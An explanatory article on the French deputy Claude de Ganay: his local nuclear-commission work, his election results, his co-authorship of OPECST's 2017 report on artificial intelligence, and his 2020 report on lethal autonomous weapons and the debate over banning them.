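# Claude de Ganay: political career and role in France's 2017 parliamentary report on artificial intelligence

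## What offices has Claude de Ganay held?

Claude de Ganay (born 1953) is a French centre-right politician who represented part of the Loiret, a department south of Paris, in the National Assembly from June 2012 to June 2022. He and the Socialist senator Dominique Gillot wrote the March 2017 parliamentary report on artificial intelligence, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* ("For controlled, useful and demystified artificial intelligence"). They wrote it for OPECST, Parliament's office for assessing science and technology. He also held office in the Loiret, where for several years he chaired a commission that monitors the safety of a nuclear power station.

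The National Assembly is the lower house of the French Parliament, and its 577 members are called deputies. Each represents a constituency that elects one deputy. To win in the first round, a candidate needs a majority of the votes and the support of at least a quarter of registered voters. If no one meets both conditions, a second round is held a week later between the top two candidates and anyone else whose first-round vote reached 12.5% of registered voters. The candidate with the most votes in that round wins. Each deputy also joins one of eight standing committees, permanent groups that examine bills in a given field before the full chamber debates them.

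### Local office and the Dampierre commission

De Ganay was a vice-president of the general council of the Loiret, the department's elected council, which has been called the departmental council since 2015. He signed the CLI de Dampierre-en-Burly's *Rapport d'activités 2013* as chair of the commission, deputy and vice-president of the general council. It remains uncertain which canton he represented, when he first joined the council, what his profession was outside politics and whether he held any municipal office.

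A *commission locale d'information*, or CLI, informs the public about a nuclear site and monitors its safety. Only the operator, EDF, and the nuclear safety authority, ASN, have the power to run or stop the plant. The four reactors at Dampierre-en-Burly, on the Loire, produced 25.58 terawatt-hours in 2015, which EDF put at seven times the consumption of the Loiret. The plant's commission had 55 members, at least half of whom had to be elected officials, and received only 5,000 euros a year from ASN, according to CLI de Dampierre-en-Burly's *Réunion de bureau du 21 mars 2016* (2016).

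Much of the commission's work in these years followed from the Fukushima accident of March 2011. That May, ASN asked French operators to test their plants against extreme events, and in November members of the commission commented on EDF's answer for Dampierre. In CLI de Dampierre-en-Burly's *Evaluation complémentaire de sûreté* (2011), members objected that the exercise left out terrorism and the emergency services outside the plant. They asked whether a safety perimeter of 10 kilometres was enough when the Japanese authorities had needed 20. According to one passage, a 170-year flood of the Loire would leave only two bridges in the Loiret passable, and a 500-year flood would leave none, so staff living south of the river might be unable to relieve their colleagues well before the water reached the level in the safety study. The commission presented these as individual remarks, not as a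 unanimous opinion, so they do not show what de Ganay thought.

By 2013, the first year for which his chairmanship is certain, the commission was following up on the tests. It met in plenary on 11 February, 28 June and 7 November. (The CLI de Dampierre-en-Burly gave the total as three meetings in one place and four in another, but listed only these.) Members discussed post-Fukushima work at the plant in February and November. In June they discussed the amount of radioactive waste on the site, its containment and its eventual destination. In November they also heard about recent incidents at level 1, the lowest of the seven levels on the international scale.

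Three commission members accompanied ASN on a 4 September inspection of the plant's use of contractors, and the commission discussed the inspection at its November meeting. Eight members toured reactor 3 on 20 November, during its ten-yearly shutdown.

It is harder to tell how much of this de Ganay did himself. The bureau, a small steering group, prepared the meetings, and the attendance lists for March 2016 and January 2017 do not include the chair. The minutes do show him as a go-between. In 2016 an association of subcontracted and temporary nuclear workers asked to join the commission. One bureau member was in favour, but the others feared the association would use the meetings to air grievances against employers. The decision belonged to the president of the departmental council, and the bureau agreed to send a note on the matter through de Ganay.

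The same position caused some friction the following winter. A steam ejector at the plant had been disturbing residents since December, and EDF had told nearby mayors and the commission's chair. The bureau thought EDF should have explained more to the public. According to CLI de Dampierre-en-Burly's *Réunion de bureau du 16 janvier 2017* (2017), it also asked EDF to inform the vice-chair at the same time as de Ganay in future, so that every member could get the news. This reads like a mild complaint that information was stopping at the chair, although the request was addressed to EDF. The agenda for the next plenary included extending the plant's emergency planning zone to 20 kilometres, the distance members had raised in 2011.

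De Ganay had resigned the chair by the end of that summer. The president of the departmental council appointed Claude Boissay, the councillor for Beaugency, to succeed him, and de Ganay stayed on as an ordinary member in his capacity as deputy. CLI de Dampierre-en-Burly's *Réunion de bureau du 05 septembre 2017* (2017) gives no reason for the change, but records that the secretary was to ask de Ganay whether he wished to remain one of the commission's four representatives in the national association of such bodies.

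The timing suggests a link with the 2014 law on holding several offices, which barred deputies from combining their seat with a senior local post from the June 2017 election onwards. French politicians had long combined the two, as de Ganay did in 2013. In a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the government attributed nearly 10% of mayors' departures since March 2014 to the relevant article of the electoral code, LO 141-1. *Amendement no 210* (Dumont, Boucard and colleagues, 2017) proposed that ministers should not be mayors either, but the Assembly rejected it.

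Article LO 141-1 also bars deputies from serving as president or vice-president of a departmental council, though they may keep an ordinary council seat. De Ganay therefore had to give up any vice-presidency he still held in June 2017. It is unclear whether he still held one, because the firm evidence for it predates the March 2015 elections, which renewed the entire departmental assembly on a new map of cantons (Conseil départemental du Loiret, 2022). The article does not list the chair of a CLI among the forbidden posts. He probably gave up that chair while shedding departmental duties, since the council's president chooses who holds it, but this is inferred from the dates.

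The ban on mayors did not affect Dampierre-en-Burly, where Serge Mercadié was already mayor. In the March 2015 town bulletin, Commune de Dampierre-en-Burly's *Au cœur de Dampierre* (2015), he marked a year since the voters had given their confidence.

### Ten years in the National Assembly

The Loiret's third constituency covers the largely rural south of the department, including Gien and Sully-sur-Loire. It favoured the centre-right. Jean-Louis Bernard had held it since 1993, first for the UDF and then for the UMP, the main centre-right party, and the left's only win in the preceding decades was in 1988. De Ganay took over the UMP candidacy in 2012 and first won the seat that year. Some short biographies wrongly give the date as 2017.

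| Election | Round | De Ganay | Leading opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | First | 12,508 (29.16%) | Philippe Froment, Socialist: 13,561 (31.61%) |
| 2012 | Second | 21,378 (52.72%) | Philippe Froment: 19,170 (47.28%) |
| 2017 | First | 8,364 (23.63%) | Jihan Chelly, La République en marche: 12,519 (35.37%) |
| 2017 | Second | 14,269 (50.10%) | Jihan Chelly: 14,210 (49.90%) |
| 2022 | First | 4,502 (12.69%) | Mathilde Paris, Rassemblement national: 10,931 (30.82%) |

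Froment led the first round in 2012, shortly after François Hollande had won the presidency for the Socialists, but had few obvious sources of extra votes in this constituency. The Front de gauche, further to the left, had under 5%. The far-right Front national had 18.18%, but because turnout was about 60%, this fell short of the 12.5% of registered voters its candidate needed to stay in the race and divide the right. De Ganay gained 8,870 votes between the rounds to Froment's 5,609, and won by 2,208.

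In the Assembly, de Ganay sat on the National Defence and Armed Forces Committee during the term that began in 2017, but it is unclear when he joined. His work for OPECST was in addition to his ordinary parliamentary duties, since its members also sit on standing committees.

De Ganay stayed in the UMP when it renamed itself Les Républicains in 2015. In the party's 2016 presidential primary, he backed Bruno Le Maire, a former agriculture minister who finished far behind the winner, François Fillon. By the next parliamentary election, Le Maire was a minister under Emmanuel Macron, and de Ganay was defending his seat against Macron's party.

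That election, in June 2017, nearly ended de Ganay's parliamentary career three months after OPECST adopted the AI report. Chelly, the candidate of Macron's La République en marche, led the first round by 4,155 votes. De Ganay's 8,364 votes were below the threshold of 12.5% of registered voters, or close to 9,000 of some 70,000, and he reached the second round only because the top two candidates always do. Valid votes then fell by almost 7,000, but Chelly gained 1,691 votes and de Ganay gained 5,905, which gave de Ganay the seat by 59 votes.

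These figures don't show where the extra votes came from. The Front national's candidate had taken 19.61% in the first round and the parties to the left of the Socialists and the Greens together about 17%, so either group was large enough to supply them. With turnout at 40.20%, roughly one registered voter in five had voted for the winner, which is a thin mandate.

In the autumn of 2021, de Ganay was one of 51 right-wing members of Parliament who supported Michel Barnier, the European Union's former Brexit negotiator, for the presidential nomination of Les Républicains. Party members chose Valérie Pécresse, who received less than 5% of the vote in the presidential election of April 2022.

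In the first round of the parliamentary election in June, de Ganay this time finished fourth. Paris came first, ahead of Carine Barbier of the MoDem, a centrist party allied with Macron, who had 7,420 votes, and Kévin Merlot of the left-wing alliance, who had 6,814. De Ganay's vote had fallen by nearly half in five years. He also faced a centre-right rival, Jean-Luc Riglet of the UDI, a centrist party that often allies itself with Les Républicains. Riglet took 3,289 votes. Together the two had 7,791, which is 371 more than Barbier, who finished second and went through to the second round. Some of Riglet's voters might well have preferred Barbier to de Ganay, but a single centre-right candidate would have had a real chance of going through.

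Like de Ganay, the other Les Républicains candidates in the Loiret were eliminated in the first round. In the second round, Paris beat Barbier by 52.22% to 47.78% and won the constituency for the far-right Rassemblement national. The party held it for two years, until Constance de Pélichy, a right-wing independent, won it in the early election of 2024.

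## How did de Ganay come to co-lead the 2017 report on AI?

De Ganay sat on OPECST, which on 18 May 2016 appointed him and Gillot as its rapporteurs on AI, the members of Parliament who would conduct the study and write the report. No known source explains why OPECST chose him.

### What OPECST does

Parliament created OPECST by a law of 8 July 1983, which both chambers passed unanimously. Delvenne writes in *Analyse socio institutionnelle de l'OPECST* that Parliament wanted to be able to judge the government's decisions on science and technology independently. The office's task is to inform Parliament about the consequences of scientific and technological choices, ideally before the chambers vote on them.

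Eighteen deputies and eighteen senators sit on OPECST. Political groups are represented in proportion to their size, and the presidency alternates between the two chambers, according to OPECST's leaflet *Office parlementaire d’évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques* (2019). By its fortieth anniversary, the office had produced nearly 240 reports and 40 shorter scientific notes (Henriet and Piednoir, *L’OPECST, 40 ans de science au Parlement*, 2023).

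A study begins with a referral, a formal request from a parliamentary committee or the Bureau (governing body) of either chamber. OPECST then appoints rapporteurs, who must start with a feasibility study. According to OPECST's rules, quoted in a footnote in *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017), this study must cover existing knowledge of the subject, possible lines of research, the chance of useful results in the time available and the resources needed. The rapporteurs can recommend dropping the subject, rewording the request or going ahead. If OPECST agrees to go ahead, they investigate and write a report, and the members vote on whether to adopt it.

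De Ganay was a member of OPECST by May 2016, but it is unclear when he joined. OPECST elected its officers on 17 July 2012, a month after he entered the National Assembly, and OPECST (2012) does not list him among the deputies named as vice-presidents. He was still an ordinary member in March 2017. He remained a member after the June 2017 elections, and the senator chairing the first meeting greeted him as a familiar face, according to OPECST (2017). He had left by July 2022, when OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 1* (2022) listed him among the members who had left.

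### The request and the choice of rapporteurs

De Ganay sat in the National Assembly, but the idea for the study came from the Senate, whose economic affairs committee asked OPECST to study AI on 29 February 2016. On 15 March, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo completed a 4–1 victory over Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go. The rapporteurs later cited the victory as confirmation that the request was timely, but it came too late to have prompted the request.

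Gillot, a senator for the Val-d'Oise, north of Paris, had an interest in AI that is fairly easy to trace. In 2015 she followed the annual conference of French university presidents, which touched on AI. Its theme was "University 3.0", and the philosopher Bernard Stiegler opened it. She also chaired the national council for scientific, technical and industrial culture, which helps the ministers of culture and research decide how to bring science to the public. In June 2016 she told OPECST that two open letters had also caught her attention. The first, from January 2015, warned of the potential dangers of AI and gathered over 5,000 signatures in a year. The second, from July 2015, called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

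De Ganay and Gillot wrote that they were both already convinced of the subject's importance. They described Gillot's background but added only that de Ganay shared her wish to spread scientific culture. They mentioned no conference, earlier work or personal interest that had led him to AI.

According to the minutes of the June meeting (OPECST, *Compte rendu n° 78*, 2016), Gillot said the two of them were not scientists but curious people, *honnêtes hommes* in the seventeenth-century sense of people with a broad general education.

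OPECST often paired members from different chambers and opposing parties. For example, a Socialist deputy, Anne-Yvonne Le Dain, and a centre-right senator, Bruno Sido, had written its report on digital security. Since one rapporteur on AI was a Socialist senator, a centre-right deputy was a natural choice for the other. But de Ganay was not the only centre-right deputy on OPECST. Jean-Sébastien Vialatte, a vice-president of the office from the same party, had already co-written a report on new technologies for exploring and treating the brain, which looks like more relevant experience.

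Neither de Ganay's work on the Dampierre nuclear commission nor his seat on the defence committee explains much about how he came to co-lead the report. The commission work was more relevant to radioactive waste, another of OPECST's subjects. When that subject came up in June 2016, the chair proposed the two members who had written the previous evaluation. It is unclear whether de Ganay already sat on the defence committee in 2016, and the AI report left out military uses.

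### Planning the study

The rapporteurs presented their feasibility study on 28 June 2016, less than six weeks after their appointment. They had met eight researchers and heads of research bodies and consulted Laurent Gouzènes, an AI specialist on OPECST's scientific council. OPECST had studied related subjects, including robots and the law, digital health and the use of big data in agriculture, but never AI as a whole. The nearest equivalent outside OPECST was a draft report on civil law rules for robotics by Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament, published on 31 May.

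Gillot described the existing technologies and the state of French research. De Ganay then covered likely developments, the scope of the study and how he and Gillot planned to work. Time was the main constraint, because France would hold presidential, parliamentary and Senate elections in 2017 and both rapporteurs' seats were up for renewal. De Ganay told his colleagues that, leaving out the summer, they had about six months, whereas an OPECST report normally took at least a year. He therefore proposed an exploratory study that would not try to cover everything.

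The rapporteurs divided the subject into nine fields and gave priority to five: public research, private research, philosophy and ethics, politics and law, and education. They put research first because OPECST specialised in science and technology. They approached the subject through ethics because it touched on all the other fields. They set medicine aside because it deserved a report of its own, and planned to discuss transhumanism, the project of enhancing humans through technology, only where it raised ethical questions. In June de Ganay said that they would exclude strictly economic, industrial and financial questions, but the final report included these as a lower priority.

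They also left out defence. In June 2016, de Ganay said that military AI was largely a matter for international law, over which the French Parliament had little power, and that information on such a sensitive subject would be extremely hard to get. The final report repeated both reasons, saying that the field called for international regulation and that military research was confidential. The second reason seems stronger to me, but only in that confidentiality limits what anyone could find out in six months.

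The first is less convincing, because Parliament can still question the government about France's position in international talks. The decision also removed the letter on autonomous weapons, a subject that had helped draw Gillot to AI.

The rapporteurs did later meet people who worked on defence. The final report lists the deputy director for innovation at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the director of IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence services. It also lists Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, as a participant in a colloquium. These contacts might have supported a short chapter on policy, though they would not have given the rapporteurs access to confidential research.

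OPECST's rapporteurs usually worked with a group of outside specialists, but de Ganay and Gillot did not want one. Jean-Yves Le Déaut, the Socialist deputy who chaired OPECST, urged them to reconsider. He said that the group need only meet once at the start and once at the end, and that specialists who put their names to a report gave it more authority. Gillot feared quarrels between experts and too much guidance. De Ganay objected first that meetings would be hard to schedule, and then that he and Gillot wanted to be free. He said that scientific backing was important, but that scientists should not hold them back.

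OPECST recorded no compromise. Le Déaut put the feasibility study to a vote and the members approved it unanimously, although only 13 were present, four of them deputies. The final report's account of its methods mentions no working group, so the rapporteurs appear to have avoided one. Working without one gave them more freedom, but no standing panel of specialists shared responsibility for the result.

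### Hearings and visits

The investigation began in September 2016 and stopped at the end of February 2017, when Parliament suspended its work for the elections. The rapporteurs held private hearings in Paris on six days in October and November. They heard from the mathematician Stéphane Mallat; the lawyer Alain Bensoussan, who wanted robots to have legal rights; and Verity Harding, who ran public affairs at DeepMind. They also met two representatives of the Association française contre l'intelligence artificielle, which wanted a worldwide legal ban on AI research.

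The main public event was a day of round tables at the Senate on 19 January 2017. The speakers included junior minister for digital affairs Axelle Lemaire, the head of the data protection authority, and representatives of Google and Facebook. De Ganay chaired the first round table, on AI technologies, according to the minutes OPECST published in the report's second volume. The rapporteurs had planned two such days but held one.

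De Ganay and Gillot said the hearings drew a record audience for the Senate. By their count, 97,182 people watched live on Facebook and another 8,600 watched the recording there by the end of January, while the video on the Senate's own website had 1,839 views. These figures don't measure how long people watched.

The rapporteurs also made five trips:

| Destination | Dates | People and organisations on the report's list |
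|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 21–22 September 2016 | Researchers from the Human Brain Project and the Blue Brain Project, which build computer models of the brain |
| Arcachon, south-west France | 26–30 September 2016 | A seminar on AI ethics organised by CERNA, the ethics commission of France's public digital research bodies |
| London, Oxford and Cambridge | 13–16 December 2016 | The Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute, the chair of the House of Commons science committee, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk |
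| Washington, Boston and the San Francisco area | 22–29 January 2017 | Senator Ted Cruz, the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google, Apple, Facebook and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell |
| Brussels | 8–9 February 2017 | Mady Delvaux, the European Commission's robotics and AI unit, and the European Economic and Social Committee |

Several of these organisations took the long-term dangers of AI seriously. The list includes Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied threats to humanity's survival. It also includes Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute in Boston, which had published the January 2015 letter. Two others were from OpenAI, then a research organisation just over a year old: Jack Clark, who handled strategy and communications, and the researcher Catherine Olsson. The rapporteurs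 therefore had access to people who could defend the letter, which their report later dismissed as lacking any serious argument.

It is harder to establish which of these people de Ganay met, because the report lists them all as people whom "the rapporteurs" met and doesn't record who went on each trip. He was probably at the Brussels meetings. When OPECST discussed the report in March, Gillot said that the Commission's staff had greatly disappointed them both. De Ganay confirmed this, saying that "our" contacts there had not even known of the White House and House of Commons reports on AI. For Geneva, Arcachon, Britain and the United States, the joint list is the only evidence.

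On 14 February, shortly after the Brussels trip, the Commission supérieure du numérique et des postes (CSNP), a parliamentary body concerned with digital and postal services, held a colloquium on AI at the National Assembly. Its record of the event, *Intelligence Artificielle* (2017), names de Ganay and Gillot as the two members OPECST had put in charge of the subject.

### Adoption

On 14 March 2017, OPECST examined the report, one of five it considered in February and March as the parliamentary term ended. The rapporteurs again divided the presentation: Gillot explained the history of AI and how the technologies worked, then de Ganay covered the state of research and the issues it raised. In the discussion, he said that the scientific community had been eagerly awaiting the report and that he and Gillot had approached the work without preconceptions.

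The members adopted the report unanimously, subject to some wording corrections. The vote made it an official OPECST report but did not commit the government or either chamber to its proposals. On 15 March, Le Déaut filed it with the National Assembly and Sido with the Senate.

The published text seems to have changed slightly after that. At the meeting on 14 March, Gillot said she was still waiting for the details of the government's national plan for AI, which she expected by the end of the month. The report's conclusion refers to those details as already published.

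## What did de Ganay work on after 2017, and what became of the report?

De Ganay stayed on OPECST after the June 2017 elections and co-wrote a report on blockchains for the office in 2018. In 2020 he co-wrote a report for the defence committee on lethal autonomous weapons, a subject he and Gillot had left out of the 2017 report. Other members of Parliament working on AI mentioned the 2017 report in 2018 and 2024, mostly as a forerunner, but no available evidence links it to any later policy.

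### Blockchains

A blockchain is a register of transactions that its users keep jointly, without a trusted third party. Bitcoin is the best-known use. A fact-finding mission of the National Assembly asked OPECST to study the technology, and on 22 March 2018 the office appointed de Ganay, the deputy Valéria Faure-Muntian and the senator Ronan Le Gleut as rapporteurs, according to an activity report published by the Assemblée nationale. In a briefing that April, *Understanding Blockchains*, Faure-Muntian, de Ganay and Le Gleut (2018) judged the technology extremely promising well beyond cryptocurrencies, but generally not mature enough for large-scale use. They wanted more research on its limited scalability and high energy consumption. They presented the full report on 14 June (OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 18* (2018)) and filed it on 20 June as *Les enjeux technologiques des blockchains (chaînes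 de blocs)*. All three signed it, so it doesn't show de Ganay's individual views.

### The mission on autonomous weapons

The defence committee set up its mission in November 2019, with de Ganay and Fabien Gouttefarde as rapporteurs and nine other members. Before his election, Gouttefarde had helped negotiate the Montreux document, a non-binding text on private military companies, as part of the French team. In *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*, de Ganay and Gouttefarde (2020) describe their task as a specific study of lethal autonomous weapons, and it did not cover military AI as a whole.

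Over nearly seven months they held about thirty hearings and travelled to Brussels and Washington, but the Covid lockdown prevented a planned trip to Geneva. They heard from French military intelligence, the head of Dassault Aviation, the Red Cross and officials from the Pentagon and the State Department. In Washington they also met campaigners for a ban, including a representative of the Future of Life Institute, which was on the 2017 report's list of contacts.

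### What counts as autonomous

Much of the debate over these weapons turns on what the word "autonomous" covers. The rapporteurs adopted a definition from Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, the director of a military research institute. Under it, the weapon must be able to choose and engage a target alone in a changing environment. They then placed it on a six-level scale devised by the researcher Thierry Berthier:

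| Level | What the machine does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Moves and fires by remote control | Operates everything |
| L1 | Copies the operator's movements and fires at the operator's target | Leads, with the machine duplicating each action |
| L2 | Finds its own route and suggests possible targets | Gives directions, picks the targets and authorises fire |
| L3 | Moves and identifies targets by itself | Authorises fire |
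| L4 | Selects a target and decides to fire | Can switch the machine off and take back control |
| L5 | Selects a target and decides to fire | Can stop the machine only by destroying it |

De Ganay and Gouttefarde count only L5 weapons as lethal autonomous weapons. But an L4 weapon also decides to fire by itself, and although a person can stop it, they may have very little time. Under this definition, everyone can oppose lethal autonomous weapons while continuing to develop machines that choose whom to shoot.

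The definition also allowed the rapporteurs to conclude that no such weapons existed yet. Their hardest case was the SGR-A1, a South Korean gun turret on the border with North Korea, which can detect a target and fire without human intervention. They classed it as automated because it is fixed in place and fires only when pre-programmed conditions are met. The distinction is defensible, but it is hard to reconcile with their statement, a few lines earlier, that existing systems have no autonomy at all in firing.

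Gouttefarde gave the committee another example, the Spice 250, an Israeli glide bomb with a range of 100 kilometres. It compares its sensor data with a database of about 300 targets, and if it loses its main target, it can head for a second one. The rapporteurs had asked witnesses whether this was AI and got conflicting answers. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2020), Gouttefarde conceded that the line between autonomy and automation was already complicated.

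### Against the weapons and against a ban

The rapporteurs fiercely opposed developing fully autonomous weapons, but they also opposed a preventive ban. They thought banning weapons that did not exist would be futile, and feared that a loosely worded text would cover systems France already relied on or end funding for research with other uses. For the same reasons, they had reservations about a September 2018 European Parliament resolution that called for a binding ban, though they agreed with its demand for human control.

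They also argued that a treaty was of little use without the main military powers. The 1997 Ottawa convention on anti-personnel mines had 164 member states, but the United States, Russia, India and Pakistan were not among them. The 2008 Oslo convention on cluster munitions had 106, but most of the big producers and owners of these weapons had not joined.

The first argument is weak, because a preventive ban always covers something nobody has built yet, and the rapporteurs thought it dangerous to let states develop these weapons unchecked. The worry about loose wording is more serious, but it is an argument for a narrow ban, and their own definition would have supplied one. The absence of the great powers is the hardest objection to answer, but the rapporteurs only counted member states. A better test would have been whether the two conventions had reduced the use of mines or cluster munitions.

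They proposed instead to continue talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which had 121 member states, including the United States, Russia and China. France had helped start these talks in 2013. By 2019 the members had adopted eleven legally non-binding guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. De Ganay and Gouttefarde wanted the convention's 2021 review conference to adopt a solemn political declaration or a resolution, and supported a Franco-German plan for a political commitment with regular reviews of the technology.

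Most of their other recommendations were about keeping up with competitors. They wanted universities to give researchers more credit for applied work, and the state to have more influence over the subjects of publicly funded research. They recommended investing in two fields, data processing and learning algorithms. They also proposed a French military robotics sector that would bring large firms and start-ups together, more robotics competitions, and closer monitoring of what foreign powers were building. They asked for a common European position on autonomous weapons and a European defence fund that would still pay for research on autonomy.

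The report ended with a draft resolution for the Assembly that opposed weapons beyond human control and supported the Geneva talks and spending on military AI. It defined these weapons even more narrowly, as those that could set or change their own objectives without human approval and were subject to no human supervision or chain of command. De Ganay joked, with some regret, that this was an *en même temps* ("at the same time") report, using a phrase associated with Macron's habit of holding two positions together.

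The committee voted unanimously on 22 July 2020 to publish the report. The vote did not cover the resolution, for which the rapporteurs still had to collect signatures.

### The case for a ban

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots made the main opposing case. The coalition had 85 member organisations in 48 countries when the Campagne contre les robots tueurs' *Pourquoi la France doit s'opposer au développement des robots tueurs* (2018) appeared, and about 160 by the time of the mission. It gave its views to the rapporteurs before they published, so they were responding to its case.

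The campaign held that only a treaty banning the weapons would be a credible answer. It considered political declarations a useful step, but said they could not stop the weapons' development. Bénédicte Jeannerod, head of Human Rights Watch's French office, pointed out that the Geneva convention works by consensus, which makes a strong text unlikely. The campaign preferred to negotiate through the UN General Assembly or a separate process among willing states, as with mines and cluster munitions. It expected this to be faster and more ambitious.

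Both sides cited the same two treaties, the campaign as proof that willing states could agree on a strong rule without waiting for everyone, and the rapporteurs as rules that the most important states had ignored. The Red Cross took neither side on where to negotiate, but it did not accept the lack of an agreed definition as a reason to delay. De Ganay and Gouttefarde also report that, according to several unnamed witnesses, large American technology companies were funding the campaigns for a ban to distract attention from their own products. This claim is hard to judge, and the rapporteurs offer no evidence for it.

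Bastien Lachaud, a member of the mission from the left-wing party La France insoumise, responded to the finished report in a statement printed with it. He saw a contradiction in calling for limits on these weapons while promoting research on military AI. He argued that if France tried to gain an advantage during the talks, other countries would see the talks as a delaying tactic or a formality. He also warned that a narrow definition could divert attention from serious misuse of less autonomous systems, and he wanted specific cases recognised internationally as red lines. But he asked for limits on development and a ban on proliferation, which is less than the campaign wanted.

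### Killer robots, myth and reality

In 2017 de Ganay and Gillot set out to "demystify" AI and dismissed the 2015 open letter about its dangers. The 2020 report takes a similar approach to killer robots. The stated aim of its first part is to separate myth from reality, and the rapporteurs repeatedly cite Terminator as the image to dispel. De Ganay told the committee that this image was sensationalist and fed irrational fears. He complained that France Inter, a public radio station, had spoken only of killer robots when it covered the report that morning, and had never used the official term.

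He was more receptive to concerns that did not depend on a Terminator-like machine. In the same presentation, he said that Parliament could not ignore public concern about robots on the battlefield. He mentioned biased training data and noted that AlphaGo had made 17 moves its programmers could not explain. He said this would be a serious difficulty for anyone thinking of letting a machine decide to kill.

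The rapporteurs took turns reading a joint presentation, so de Ganay's answers to questions are probably a better guide to his own views. According to the Assemblée nationale, he said he found semi-autonomous weapons more convincing than fully autonomous ones, especially for defence against drone swarms and very fast missiles. When a colleague raised concerns about private military companies, he added that terrorist groups were a concern too. Asked about liability, he mentioned the lawyer Alain Bensoussan's proposal to give robots legal personality, which he expected to lead to long debates. He wondered whether the law would then have to recognise that robots could feel or love.

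De Ganay thought the popular image of killer robots was a fantasy, but he still wanted international rules in place before anyone built fully autonomous weapons.

The weapons report remained a reference. A speaker at the defence committee recalled it a year later during a discussion of drones (Assemblée nationale, 2021), and the École de guerre économique's *Bataille informationnelle et perception des robots de guerre* counts it among the texts that structured the French debate on killer robots. The argument over a ban also continued. In June 2026, Pribetich's *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (n° 2748)* (2026) proposed a text supporting a legally binding treaty. The Assembly's foreign affairs committee took up the text on 15 July (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 80*, 2026).

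### What became of the 2017 report

Prime Minister Édouard Philippe soon commissioned the government's own AI report from Cédric Villani, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who had become a deputy and OPECST's first vice-president. Villani presented it in March 2018, after six months' work.

OPECST heard Villani on 5 April. Gérard Longuet, the senator who chaired the office, recalled the 2017 report and named both its rapporteurs, then praised Villani for going beyond a review of the state of the art and opening up ways for the government to act. Villani said that AI needed explaining and should not be left to experts, and that de Ganay and Gillot had already insisted on this. OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2018) therefore credits the 2017 report with this theme, but does not show that Villani took any proposal from it.

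Villani chose health, transport, the environment and defence as the four sectors for state action, two of which the 2017 rapporteurs had set aside. He also had far more influence than they did over what happened next. His team worked closely with the government while it prepared its national AI strategy, and Macron presented that strategy at the same event as his report.

This makes it difficult to credit the 2017 report with later measures that resemble its proposals. De Ganay and Gillot had wanted stronger public research. Villani recommended four to six AI research centres, and the government announced that Inria, the national institute for digital science, would coordinate them. By July 2020 the state was funding a group of interdisciplinary AI institutes, and de Ganay and Gouttefarde were complaining that none of the work selected for funding concerned defence. They did not link the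 institutes to the 2017 report. Their introduction, which sets military AI in the context of French policy, cites Villani's report but not the one de Ganay had co-written.

The 2017 report also proposed a national institute for the ethics of AI and robotics, but what followed matches this proposal less closely. In January 2020 the armed forces ministry set up an 18-member ethics committee, whose first subjects were enhanced soldiers and autonomous weapons. However, the idea for the committee came from the ministry's own AI task force, and the committee deals only with defence.

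OPECST returned to AI after ChatGPT's release, at the request of the governing bodies of both chambers. In *ChatGPT, et après ?*, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024) present their historical chapter as a continuation of the March 2017 report. Like their predecessors, they think science fiction helps to explain why people expect too much of AI and sometimes fear it without good reason. But they give the feared scenarios more space than the 2017 report did, and set out the positions of pessimists and optimists on existential risk. They consider human-level AI possible but not certain, and an existential threat even less likely.

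Sabatou and colleagues made 18 proposals, and none of the headings mentions the 2017 report, though some of the proposals overlap with ones de Ganay and Gillot had made. De Ganay and Gillot had wanted schools to teach computing, including AI, and the new rapporteurs asked for AI training for everyone from schoolchildren to working adults. OPECST was still asking for this kind of teaching seven years later, which suggests it thought the work was unfinished. The new rapporteurs also criticised the national strategy, which they thought had started slowly. Their last proposal was to have OPECST regularly monitor and evaluate the government's AI policy.
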